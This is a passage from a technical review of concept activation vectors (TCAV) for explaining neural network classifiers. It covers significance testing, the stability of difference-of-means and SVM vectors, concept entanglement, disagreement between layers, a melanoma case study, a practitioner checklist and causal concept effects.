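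Results from Pfau and colleagues suggest that such errors are frequent. They applied TCAV's t-test to GoogLeNet using concepts that appear unrelated to the class, namely colours for "apron" and textures for "great white shark". Every concept came out significant, with or without the Bonferroni correction. They explain that the t-test underestimates how much the scores of meaningless vectors vary.

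Their alternative is a permutation test. They shuffle the concept labels among the example photos, train a vector on the shuffled labels, and compute its score. They repeat this 500 times, and the p-value is the share of shuffled vectors whose score is at least as far from neutral as the real vector's. This compares the concept's score with the whole range of chance scores, not just their average. In the same two cases, the test produced false positives for 5 and 13 per cent of the concepts before the Bonferroni correction, and for none after.

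The comparison has two weaknesses. Pfau and colleagues also replaced the gradient with a step of fixed length along the CAV, so the change of test may not explain the whole improvement. And nobody knows for certain that colour has no effect on GoogLeNet's apron label. Still, the permutation test is the better choice, because it addresses the flaw in comparing averages. With 500 shuffles the p-value moves in steps of 0.002, so an analyst who corrects for many layers and concepts needs more shuffles.

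### Logistic regression, support vector machines and difference of means

Any linear classifier can supply the CAV. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of activations into a probability that the photo shows the concept, and adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels. A linear support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups, and only the photos on or inside the margin, called support vectors, affect the result. Difference of means subtracts the average activation of the random photos from the average activation of the concept photos, which requires no training.

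Schmalwasser and colleagues use a version of the last method that they call FastCAV:

v ∝ (mean activation of concept photos) − (mean activation of all photos)

Suppose the concept photos average (4, 2) and an equal number of random photos average (1, −2). The mean of all photos is (2.5, 0), so FastCAV gives (1.5, 2), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length one. The difference of means gives (3, 4), which also scales to (0.6, 0.8). The two methods also agree when the groups differ in size, because the overall mean always lies on the line between the two group means.

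This shortcut can give the same direction as more elaborate classifiers. Fisher's linear discriminant also starts from the difference between the means but corrects for each group's spread. If both groups have the same spread in every direction, the correction leaves the direction unchanged. An SVM is equivalent to Fisher's discriminant applied only to the support vectors, and in a space with far more coordinates than photos, most photos are support vectors. In ResNet-50's last block, with 50 photos in each group, 77 per cent of the concept photos and 98 per cent of the random photos were support vectors.

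Real activations don't meet these conditions exactly, so Schmalwasser and colleagues compared the methods on eight image classifiers. FastCAV was 46.4 times as fast as the SVM on average, and up to 63.6 times as fast. In ResNet-50's last block, computing a CAV took 0.3 seconds with FastCAV and 13.8 with the SVM. Wenkmann and Garreau at one point quote the 46-fold figure as a gain over logistic regression, but the baseline was the SVM. A smaller experiment added other classifiers for computing CAVs, and the table shows its averages over several layers of ResNet-50. The last column gives the cosine similarity between CAVs computed for the same concept with different random sets, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

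| Method | Seconds per CAV | Accuracy on new photos | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (FastCAV) | 0.016 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Linear SVM | 2.9 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Logistic regression | 8.4 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

A similarity of 0.40 corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees, so two SVM runs for one concept can give very different vectors. FastCAV's 0.79 still corresponds to 38 degrees, and in the two-coordinate example, 13 degrees was enough to reverse the conclusion. Such angles matter less in a space with 100,000 coordinates, because much of the difference can lie in directions that hardly affect the logit. When Schmalwasser and colleagues computed TCAV scores for ladybirds in GoogLeNet, "polka-dotted" and "striped" were more important than "zigzagged" with both methods, and the FastCAV scores mostly varied less between runs.

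FastCAV is stable from run to run because the concept photos stay the same and only the estimate of the overall mean changes. By contrast, the SVM relearns its boundary each time, and its training procedure is partly random. Agreement between runs is therefore not evidence that the vector represents the concept well.

FastCAV sometimes fails. In one layer of the image classifier ViT-B/16, an SVM separated a concept from random photos with 95 per cent accuracy, while FastCAV reached only 55 per cent. Schmalwasser and colleagues think this happens when the group means are close together compared with the spread of the photos. The two methods' accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points for 2.8 per cent of the CAVs, and FastCAV was more accurate in most of those cases. A sensible routine is to start with difference of means, check its accuracy on new photos, and fit another classifier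 if the accuracy is poor.

### How many random examples, and how many runs

Kim and colleagues recommended repeating the analysis but gave no theory for how many random examples or runs to use. Wenkmann and Garreau worked one out. They hold the concept photos fixed, let the number N of random examples grow, and measure the variability of a CAV as the sum of the variances of its coordinates. For logistic regression, they prove that for large N

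variability of the CAV ≈ C / N

where C is a constant that depends on the network, the layer and the concept. Ten times as many random examples cut the variance to a tenth. The proof assumes, among other things, that the random examples lie on all sides of the concept examples' average and that extremely large activations are rare. Wenkmann and Garreau derive similar results for SVMs and difference of means. The conceptual sensitivity of a single input is the CAV multiplied by a fixed gradient, so its variance also falls as 1/N.

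They tested this on four kinds of data:

- For images, they used ResNet-50, GoogLeNet, MobileNetV3 and ViT-B/16, with "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" as concepts.
- For tables, they trained a small network on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with "male" and "female" as concepts.
- For text, they took film reviews, a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT, and a newer language model, SmolLM2. Lists of positive, negative and neutral adjectives served as concepts.
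- For images combined with text, they used CLIP and LLaVA-1.5. With CLIP, the similarity between a zebra photo and the caption "a photo of a zebra" took the place of the logit.

For values of N from 10 to 300, they computed 50 CAVs, each with a fresh random sample from a pool of 1,000 to 50,000 examples. They measured how much the 50 vectors varied and repeated the procedure ten times.

Variability fell in every setting, but faster for some classifiers than others. Wenkmann and Garreau fitted curves of the form a/N + b, where N is the number of random examples and b is the variability that adding more of them doesn't remove. For the second block of layers in ResNet-50, increasing N from 10 to 300 reduces the fitted variability from 0.73 to 0.03 with difference of means, from 0.87 to 0.13 with logistic regression, and only from 0.79 to 0.50 with the SVM. The 1/N rule therefore describes SVMs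 poorly in this range.

#### Why the score can stay unstable

As the analyst adds random examples, the variance of the TCAV score often falls at first and then levels off, even while the CAV continues to stabilise. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline inputs, whose conceptual sensitivity is zero or close to it. For example, if a photo's true sensitivity is 0.02 and a single random example contributes noise with a standard deviation of 1, then with 100 random examples the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its sign is wrong 42 per cent of the time. With 300 examples it is still wrong 36 per cent of the time, and reducing this to 2 per cent takes about 10,000. If the true sensitivity is exactly zero, the estimate is equally likely to be positive or negative however many examples the analyst adds. Borderline photos also don't cancel each other out, because they share a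 CAV and a small change in its direction can flip many of their signs together.

The size of the problem varies a lot. The constant part of the fitted curve corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.04 in the score for the second block of ResNet-50 with logistic regression, which rarely matters. It corresponds to 0.15 for one layer of the BERT classifier and 0.31 for "male" in one layer of the census network with an SVM, where a single score is close to useless.

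Borderline inputs probably explain only part of the instability in TCAV scores. In the same layer of the census network, the fitted standard deviation of the scores at N = 300 is about 0.08 with difference of means and 0.32 with the SVM. The SVM's vectors were still varying at that point, so some of the instability in its scores must come from the vectors. Switching to difference of means may therefore stabilize the scores as well as the vectors.

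#### Dividing up the budget

Averaging the scores from *s* independent runs divides the variance by *s*, whether or not using more random examples per run would also reduce it. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed this by dividing 2,000 random images among different numbers of runs. For analysts who need the vector itself, for example to steer a network's behaviour by adding it to the activations, they recommend using difference of means and putting as many random examples as possible into a single run. For those who need the TCAV score, they recommend splitting the same examples over several runs of modest size and averaging the results.

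The number of runs needed depends on the precision required. An analyst can estimate the standard deviation of the score from a few pilot runs, divide it by the acceptable standard error, and square the result. For a standard deviation of 0.15 and an acceptable standard error of 0.03, this gives 25 runs. With a standard deviation of 0.04, two runs would reach the same precision. The 500 runs in the original method are far more than are usually needed to estimate the average score, although a permutation test may require hundreds of vectors.

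Averaging over these runs only reduces the variation that comes from the choice of random examples. In further experiments, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept examples and found that larger sets also made the CAV more stable. The usual procedure keeps the concept examples the same in every run, so the standard deviation doesn't include the variation that comes from choosing them. An analyst with enough concept photos can include it by drawing a different subset for each run.

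The constants also differ between set-ups. In the census network, stronger regularisation (a larger penalty on the classifier's weights) made the CAVs more stable, and one way of rescaling the activations made the sensitivities vary more. The classifier's random starting point made almost no difference. Wenkmann and Garreau advise remeasuring the variability after any change of network, layer or software.

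### Replacing the count with a smooth score

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) disputes the advice to split the examples between runs. A run with fewer random examples has a noisier CAV, which pushes the expected score towards 0.5. Suppose a photo's sensitivity is positive and equals one standard error when a single run uses all the examples. That run gets the sign right 84 per cent of the time. If the examples are split between five runs, each run gets the sign right only 67 per cent of the time, so the average over the five is more stable but understates the concept's influence.

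Splitting reduces the error for photos with borderline sensitivity but increases it for photos with clear sensitivity. Under Schnoor and colleagues' model, the mean squared error for this photo (where the correct value is 1) is about the same either way, 0.16 for one run and 0.15 for five. If the sensitivity were only a fifth of a standard error, splitting would lower the error from 0.42 to 0.27. If it were two standard errors, splitting would raise the error from 0.02 to 0.06.

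Schnoor and colleagues propose to keep all the examples in one run and replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one:

smooth score = average over the class of Φ(κ · S(x) / τ(x))

τ(x) is the standard error of the sensitivity for input x, and κ sets how sharply the score changes with sensitivity. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. A photo with a clearly positive sensitivity counts as nearly 1, and a borderline one counts as about one half. With κ = 1, and no prior reason to expect either sign, each photo's value is the probability that its true sensitivity is positive. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the smooth score has the same expected value as an average over *s* ordinary runs, and under the model its variance is never larger. As κ grows very large, the score approaches the original count.

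In the five-photo example, the fourth photo's sensitivity went from 0.40 to −0.12 when the CAV turned, so its vote went from 1 to 0. If its standard error is 0.4 and κ is 1, its value goes from 0.84 to 0.39, a drop of 0.45 instead of 1.

The extra work is estimating τ. This is simple for difference of means, because the sensitivity is then the gradient times the activations, averaged over the concept photos, minus the same average over the random photos. The textbook standard error for a difference between two averages therefore applies.

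Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on photos of birds, with ten attributes, ten species and 40, 160 or 400 examples in total, and redrew the examples 250 times for each setting. The ordinary count with a single CAV varied most. The smooth score with κ = 1/2 closely matched the average of five runs and varied less. The ranking of the attributes still hardly changed, so an analyst who only wants to know which concepts matter most can keep the ordinary count and average several runs. The numerical score's expected value, however, depends on the number of examples per run, so a 0.7 from runs with 50 random photos and a 0.7 from runs with 500 don't indicate equally strong evidence.

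The bird photos also led to an error that neither smoothing nor more data can remove. Some attributes are much more common in some species than in others, so a vector trained on all the photos together partly reflects species. Schnoor and colleagues built a second vector by comparing photos with and without the attribute within each species, then averaging across species. For some attributes and classes, the share of photos with a positive sensitivity differed considerably between the two vectors.

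## Checking that the concept vector stands for the named concept

Repeated runs and larger samples reduce the sampling noise that Wenkmann and Garreau measured, but they can't correct a vector that represents something other than the concept it is labeled with, such as the bird-attribute vectors that partly reflected species. An analyst therefore has to check separately that a CAV is stable and that it represents the named concept.

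### Why accuracy on new photos is not enough

High accuracy on new photos proves less than it seems to, because a "car" classifier can do well by recognising roads.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how well a classifier can recognise an object when none of its positive training photos contain it. For each of 148 kinds of object, they trained an ordinary classifier on ResNet-50's activations for 50 photos with the object and 50 without. They then ran it on more photos without the object, collected 50 that it wrongly labelled as positive, and used these as the positive examples for a second classifier. On new photos, the ordinary classifiers recognised the object with an average accuracy of 81 per cent and the classifiers trained on mistakes reached 74 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The two vectors for an object had an average cosine similarity of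 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors of "sink" and "toilet".

The experiment may overstate the problem. The ordinary classifier was trained on images of cars and selected the photos, so the selection could have passed some information about cars to the other classifier. Still, a vector learned from photos containing no cars can come close to passing the usual accuracy test for "car".

Good separation also doesn't precisely determine the vector's direction. In *Concept Boundary Vectors*, Walker (2024) rotated a CAV in small two- and three-dimensional examples, and the classifier's training error stayed low over a considerable range of angles. Two vectors can separate the same photos about equally well and still give different sensitivities.

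### How the probe dataset changes the explanation

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two parts of the Broden collection, ADE20k and Pascal, as probe datasets to explain the same network, which sorts photos into 365 kinds of scene. With each dataset, they computed CAVs for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both. The classifiers worked well, averaging 92 per cent with ADE20k and 88 with Pascal on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 means ranking every photo with the concept above every photo without it. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, and the similarity for "rock" was slightly negative.

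Sampling noise probably explains only part of this gap, because 0.08 is far below the 0.40 between repeated SVM runs on ResNet-50. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences in the datasets' make-up cause the gap. For example, dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's photos and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's.

They compared the directions of the CAVs, not the resulting TCAV scores, which may differ less. A simpler method, which predicts the network's label from the objects in a photo, gave different explanations with different datasets. With ADE20k, the label "hockey arena" depended on grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, it depended on plaything and road, and dogs were important for the label "corn field".

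They advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, but this is hard to do because few large collections have concept labels. They also recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class they explain. A network is unlikely to base its decision about a class on a concept that is harder to detect than the class. In one of their explanations, every concept used to explain "bathroom", including toilet and shower, was harder to recognise from a network's activations than the bathroom itself.

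### Entangled concepts

A vector labelled "red" is entangled with triangles if it also responds to triangles. With ordinary photos, nobody knows for certain which concepts a network should use, so Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a dataset of computer-generated pictures with four objects each. The researcher controls every object's colour, shape, texture and position. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles", so the researcher knows the correct explanation in advance.

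They trained networks on three versions of the dataset:

- In the unrestricted version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely.
- In the partly restricted version, triangles could have any colour, but no other shape could be red.
- In the fully restricted version, all triangles were red and everything red was a triangle.

The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the unrestricted version and slight positive similarity in the partly restricted version. In the fully restricted version, they were almost as similar as two "red" CAVs from different runs.

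The class "striped triangles" depends on texture and shape, not on colour. In the unrestricted version, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. In the partly restricted version, "red" also had a high score. This may have happened because the probe pictures followed the same rules as the training pictures. Every picture used to teach "red" showed red triangles, so the classifier could learn either the colour or the shape.

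Nicolson and colleagues call the high score for red misleading. The network correctly classified all 2,374 of the 5,000 test pictures that contained striped triangles, so it probably doesn't depend on red. This isn't quite proof, because in the partly restricted version a red object is always a triangle, and a network could raise the logit slightly when a picture contains red and still classify every picture correctly. The TCAV score can't distinguish such a network from one that ignores colour.

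Entanglement can also be negative. An object in Elements has only one colour, and the vectors for red, green and blue pointed partly away from each other. The "red" vector therefore also represented "not blue and not green", so a low score for red might only mean that the model associates the class with blue.

Analysts can look for entanglement by computing the cosine similarity between every pair of CAVs and comparing the results with what they know about the concepts. In ResNet-50, the CAV for "hedge" was similar to the one for "sidewalk", because many hedge photos showed a path or a road. The remedy is to add photos of hedges in other places. This check only finds entanglement between concepts that have CAVs.

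### Concepts tied to a position

A convolutional layer keeps its activations in a grid, and an ordinary CAV has separate weights for every cell. If the stripes in the example photos are mostly on the left, the vector may stand for "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues detect this with spatial norms. For each cell, they take the CAV's entries v₁ to v_D, one for each of the layer's D channels, and compute their length:

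spatial norm of a cell = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + v_D²)

In a layer with two channels, a cell with the entries 0.3 and −0.4 has a norm of 0.5. A simple average would be −0.05, which is close to zero even though both entries are large. A cell whose norm is close to zero contributes almost nothing to the conceptual sensitivity, whatever the gradient is. A heat map of the norms therefore shows which parts of the grid can influence the TCAV score.

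When the stripes could be anywhere, the norms averaged over many runs were nearly uniform, although single runs had patches that depended on the random photos. When the stripes were all on one side, the norms were high on that side. This dependence on position can be useful. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the vector for stripes on the left had a high score, while the vector for stripes on the right often did no better than chance. The network evidently treated the two positions differently, as it should.

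Spatial norms describe the vector but not its response to a particular photo. To map that response, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues multiply each activation by its CAV entry, sum the products within each cell, and add an equal share of the classifier's constant to each cell. The cell values add up to the classifier's score for the photo. The maps for "car" often highlighted wheels and stretches of road. The maps for "building" highlighted the upper corners, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor photo.

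One remedy is to average each channel over the whole grid before training the classifier, so that a channel has the same weight everywhere. This greatly reduced the corner problem for "building" but made little difference for "horse" and "dog". Averaging would be a mistake for a concept that depends on position, such as "dark corners". For other concepts, an analyst can also flip the example photos at random.

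### Why layers disagree

Each CAV belongs to one layer. Suppose *u* is a step along the "striped" vector in an earlier layer, *v* is a step along the "striped" vector in a later layer, and f is the part of the network between them. The steps have the same effect if, for every activation *a* in the earlier layer,

f(a + u) = f(a) + v

Since v is fixed, the difference f(a + u) − f(a) must be the same for every a. Differentiating with respect to a gives

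f′(a + u) = f′(a)

so the slope of f has to repeat itself after every step u. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this is only possible if f is linear, or linear plus a wave that repeats with exactly the step u. They think it unlikely that a trained network contains a wave matched to somebody's CAV.

The same step in one layer can produce different changes in the next, so no single step in the next layer matches it for every input. This happens with ReLU, the common rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −0.5 raises the output by only 0.5, and adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves the output at 0.

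The proof rules out identical effects for every input, but not similar effects for most inputs. In ResNet-50, "striped" vectors from different layers matched each other better than random vectors did, but less well than vectors that Nicolson and colleagues had optimised to match. Even the optimised vectors did not match exactly. Images generated to excite the "car" vectors suggest a reason for the mismatch. They contained box-like shapes in earlier layers and recognisable sections of cars in later layers, and a network may well respond differently to boxes and cars.

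The resulting TCAV scores can contradict each other. For the Elements class "solid red squares", the shape "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the classifiers recognised shapes with over 93 per cent accuracy in both. To find out how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues compared the layers with significant scores:

consistency score = |2 × (share of layers where the concept scores above the random average) − 1|

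With eight layers, the result is 1 if all are on the same side of the random average, 0.5 if they split six to two, and 0 if they split evenly.

| | Elements | ImageNet photos, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Average consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Score of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |
| Score of 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

Results from different layers usually agree, but in roughly one in seven combinations on real photos, the results from at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest. Testing a single layer cannot reveal this disagreement.

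In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) compared TCAV scores at earlier layers with those at the penultimate layer, just before the logits. They define agreement as 1 minus the difference between the two scores. Across five datasets, agreement was mostly above 0.75 for the last few layers, and they propose using the penultimate layer as a fast substitute for these. It is a poor substitute for layers further back. With SVM vectors, agreement for stripes and several animal classes in ResNet-50 fell from 0.95 in the nearest block to 0.44 four blocks earlier.

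*GCAV* (2025) tries to remove the disagreement between layers by building one global vector for a concept and translating it back into each layer. This makes the vectors more alike, but it may hide a real difference if the layers represent different aspects of the concept. Testing several layers and reporting the contradictions is safer. Even when the layers agree, the label may be wrong, because the same flawed photos can produce the same wrong meaning in every layer.

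### A melanoma classifier from start to verdict

Nicolson and colleagues applied these checks to skin cancer, following a 2023 project by Yan and others that used CAVs in a single layer. The original data were not public, so they trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma in a public collection, ISIC 2019. The model scored 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The concepts came from derm7pt, a set of skin images in which experts had labelled features such as streaks and vascular structures (visible blood vessels) as regular, irregular or absent. Nicolson and colleagues added dark corners, dark borders and rulers as possible confounders, which are features unrelated to the disease that might affect the prediction. For each concept, they used 70 images and trained 30 CAVs.

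The classifiers for medical concepts reached only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy with random images as negatives. When Nicolson and colleagues instead used images in which the experts had labelled the concept "absent", accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent, still well below the 80 to 90 per cent for the confounders.

The TCAV scores were much the same with either set of negatives, including the set that had produced classifiers with close to chance accuracy. Many scores were consistent across layers, and irregular features had high scores for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. An analyst who looked only at the scores could have concluded that the network relies on the same concepts as a dermatologist.

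The cosine similarities were evidence against this. Regular and irregular vascular structures are opposites, so their vectors should be unusually dissimilar. With "absent" negatives, however, the vector for regular structures had a similarity of 0.11 with the vector for irregular structures and zero or negative similarity with those for all other concepts. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the shared negatives caused this. Both vectors point away from lesions without visible vessels, so each may represent "vessels present" more than "regular" or "irregular". The pattern disappeared with random negatives, but those vectors had failed the accuracy check.

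They therefore trusted neither set of medical CAVs and did not interpret the scores. A relative CAV, with irregular structures as the positive examples and regular ones as the negatives, would have tested regularity more directly.

The confounders' vectors were more credible. In earlier layers, the spatial norms for dark corners were high in the corners. The norms for dark borders were high only at the top, which suggested a bias in the example images. Flipping the images at random improved the classifiers' accuracy and made more of the TCAV scores significant, but it barely changed the norms.

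Even so, the evidence that the network responds to dark corners was weak, because the scores varied a lot between runs. For rulers, the scores at one layer suggested a positive influence on the melanoma prediction and those at another suggested a negative one, although the two layers' classifiers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. The negative result came from ResNet-50's last block, which is unsuitable for TCAV's count. The researchers reached no conclusion about rulers.

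### Pattern-based vectors

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, trace part of the problem to using classifier weights as concept vectors. A classifier's weights separate two groups, and subtracting something unrelated to the concept can improve that separation.

Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is stripes plus brightness, the second is brightness alone, and brightness varies at random. Adding stripes to a photo changes the activations by (1, 0). The best classifier for stripes subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel the brightness, so its weights are (1, −1). If the gradient of the zebra logit is (1, 2), the true sensitivity to stripes is 1. Although the classifier separates the concept perfectly, the sensitivity along its vector, scaled to (0.71, −0.71), is −0.71, which has the wrong sign.

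The averages of the two groups differ by exactly (1, 0), because both groups have the same average brightness. A pattern-based CAV uses this difference. For concepts that are either present or absent, this is the difference of means that FastCAV computes for speed.

Pahde and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic birds. Each of ten classes had one defining part, such as a particular wing or beak, and all other parts were random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. TCAV scores for that part should therefore be far from 0.5. They were as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks with pattern-based vectors, but in only one with classifier vectors. The researchers also ran tests in which they could measure the true concept direction by adding or removing the concept. Pattern-based vectors were closer to that direction than classifier vectors in every convolutional layer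 of the network they examined.

The random parts favoured the method because nothing else regularly appeared with the concept. If the striped photos in the example above are also brighter by 1 on average, the group averages differ by (2, 1), the sum of the stripes vector (1, 0) and the brightness vector (1, 1). The new vector is therefore entangled. Pahde and colleagues leave correlated concepts to future work and note that classifier vectors are better at deciding whether a photo contains a concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that pattern-based and classifier vectors for everyday objects were very similar, and that images generated from them were usually indistinguishable.

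As in the FastCAV tests, scores varied less between runs than with an SVM. In a ResNet-50 trained on skin lesions, Aslam and colleagues measured an average standard deviation of 0.11 with pattern-based vectors and 0.27 with an SVM. Pattern-based vectors usually increased agreement between layers too, but not on ImageNet, where agreement for stripes fell as low as 0.24. Agreement is 0.5 when one layer has a neutral score of 0.5 and another has a score of 0 or 1, so 0.24 means that scores from different layers mostly supported opposite conclusions.

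Aslam and colleagues also checked the meaning of a "necktie" vector in a network that recognises blond hair. Almost nobody with blond hair wears a tie in CelebA, the collection of celebrity photos they used, so the vector should favour "not blond". It did, but a vector that meant "man" would probably have passed the same test.

### Separating beards from neckties

In CelebA, beards and neckties often appear together because both are common in photos of men, and their CAVs point in similar directions. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, separate such vectors without changing the network. They train all the CAVs together and minimise

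L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV is the usual error of the pattern-based vectors. C is a table with one CAV per row, so for vectors of length one, CCᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair. I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which is what CCᵀ would be if all the vectors were perpendicular. The penalty ‖CCᵀ − I‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the difference between the two tables. Two vectors with a similarity of 0.6 add 2 × 0.36 = 0.72 to the penalty, because each pair appears twice in the table. α sets how much the penalty counts.

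For CelebA's 40 attributes, the vectors became almost perpendicular and, on average, detected the attributes only slightly less well. Erogullari and colleagues then used the vectors to edit faces with an image generator. Moving along the original "necktie" vector also added moustaches and glasses, while the separated vector added a tie with much less effect on the rest of the face.

In another test, many photos of blond people had a date stamped on them, and often a white box as well. The network learned to use the date. Removing the original "timestamp" direction from its activations badly reduced its accuracy on clean photos, because it also damaged related concepts. Removing the separated vector instead gave good accuracy on photos with and without the date.

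Separating the concept vectors made "young" harder to detect, though it made "pale skin" easier. With a very large α, the vectors became perpendicular but no longer detected much. The method also can't separate a concept from one that is missing from the list. Perpendicular vectors aren't necessarily the right ones, either. If a network represents beards and moustaches with overlapping directions, making their vectors perpendicular moves at least one away from the direction the network uses.

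Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *ICON decomposition* that both repairs leave the underlying mistake in place, which is testing concepts one at a time. Their method divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the listed concepts and the outcome together, and reports how much is left unexplained. In simulations with a known answer, its error just before the logit was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative. The unexplained share is a useful warning that a concept may be missing from the list. But when two concepts explain the same variation, the method always assigns it to the stronger one, which can be wrong. The method also doesn't replace a TCAV score, because it measures the size of a concept's share and not whether the concept raises or lowers a class's logit.

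### A checklist before reading the score

1. Take the example photos from a source similar to the network's training data. Show the concept in varied surroundings and positions, and include negatives that have its usual surroundings without the concept, such as empty roads for "car".
2. Measure accuracy on new photos, and measure it separately on those difficult negatives. Discard a vector that is close to guessing, however sensible its TCAV scores look.
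3. Write down which concepts should be similar, unrelated or opposed, then compute the cosine similarities. If opposites turn out to be close, look at the negatives first.
4. Plot the spatial norms, and map the vector's response on a few photos. If position shouldn't matter but does, flip the photos or average over the grid.
5. Repeat the analysis in several layers, leaving out any without a later non-linear step, and report the layers that disagree.
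6. Change the negatives, the probe dataset if another is available, and the way of computing the vector. Treat a conclusion that survives only one of these choices as a result about that choice.
7. If two concepts remain entangled, try a relative or separated vector. If that fails too, report the score for the mixture ("red or triangular") or report no score.

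## Testing whether the network uses the concept

A vector can pass every check on this list and still represent a concept that plays no part in the network's decisions. Three claims about a concept are easy to confuse. The concept is readable if a classifier can recover it from a layer's activations. The output is locally sensitive to the concept if moving the activations slightly along the concept's vector changes the logit. The network relies on the concept if changing only the concept in the input changes the output.

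High accuracy on new photos is evidence only that the concept can be read from the network's activations. TCAV adds evidence that the output is sensitive to small changes along the concept vector. This suggests that the network relies on the concept only if the vector matches the change that the concept makes to the activations, and if the effect of a tiny step along the vector roughly predicts the effect of a large one.

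### Readable but unused

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A classifier could still tell past from present tense using one network's representations of new sentences, with an accuracy of 82.8 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The accuracy was 82.9 per cent for a network trained on the same number of pairs in mixed tenses.

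Much of this information came from the word vectors, which are lists of numbers representing words, learned in earlier training on other text. In a related test, starting from random word vectors lowered the accuracy for tense from 82 to 61 per cent. Any network with pretrained parts may likewise carry information that its present task does not need.

### Sensitive along the vector, indifferent to the concept

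Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, trained a network to classify pictures of a single bar as horizontal or vertical. In one version of the data, 90 per cent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 per cent of the vertical bars were green. The network still learned to ignore colour, as its prediction stayed the same when they changed only a bar's colour. TCAV nevertheless gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible. When both colours were equally common in both classes, TCAV correctly gave colour no importance.

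A simplified layer shows how this can happen. Suppose the first activation is 1 for green bars and 0 for red ones, the second is 1 for vertical bars and 0 for horizontal ones, and the logit for "vertical" equals the second activation. With equal numbers of each class, 90 per cent of green bars and 10 per cent of red bars are vertical, so the difference of means is (1, 0.8). The logit's gradient is (0, 1), so its sensitivity along this vector, scaled to unit length, is 0.62 for every picture, and the TCAV score is 1. But repainting a red bar green would change the activations by (1, 0), so the logit's sensitivity to repainting is 0. This is another case of entanglement, except that the colour vector also represents the class itself.

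### The evidence from 2018

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks for which they knew roughly what each one relied on. They collected photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and printed a caption at the bottom of each. The noise level was the probability that a random word, such as "rabbit", replaced the correct caption. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level, and measured their accuracy on photos without captions, where a network that relied on the captions should do badly.

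For cabs, the networks did well without captions at every noise level, and the TCAV score was higher for the image concept than for the caption concept. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, as did the TCAV score for the image concept. This agreement supports TCAV, but the comparison is approximate because accuracy without captions shows only whether the image is enough on its own. A network that can classify photos without captions may still use them when they are present. The two concepts also occupied separate parts of the photo, which made their vectors easier to distinguish than those of stripes and horse shape would be.

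Kim and colleagues then showed saliency maps from the same networks to 50 people recruited online. In each of six tasks, each person saw four photos with their saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The ratings identified the more important of the two only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one of the two kinds of saliency map conveyed the right answer, the other kind did not. Nobody received TCAV scores, so the experiment shows a weakness of saliency maps but not whether people would have done better with TCAV.

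Other findings from 2018 could not be checked against a known answer. The concept "arms" had a high score for the dumbbell class, which agreed with an image of a dumbbell that other researchers had generated from a network. That image showed an arm holding the weight. The concept "female" had a high score for the "apron" class. This score could be high because the network relies on the presence of women, or because the vector for "female" also includes clothing and kitchens that often appear in the same photos.

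In the medical example, a network graded photos of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). At level 4, the features that doctors use for that grade had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant feature had a low one. At level 1, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2 also had a fairly high score. This fits the network's frequent error of grading level 1 eyes as level 2, and the doctor who advised the team wanted the network to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1. The match with a known error makes the explanation more credible than a score alone would. A direct test would have been to remove the aneurysms from the photos and see whether the grade fell.

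### Editing the input

Goyal and colleagues give this kind of test a definition. The causal concept effect of a concept is

effect = average output with the concept set to present − average output with the concept set to absent

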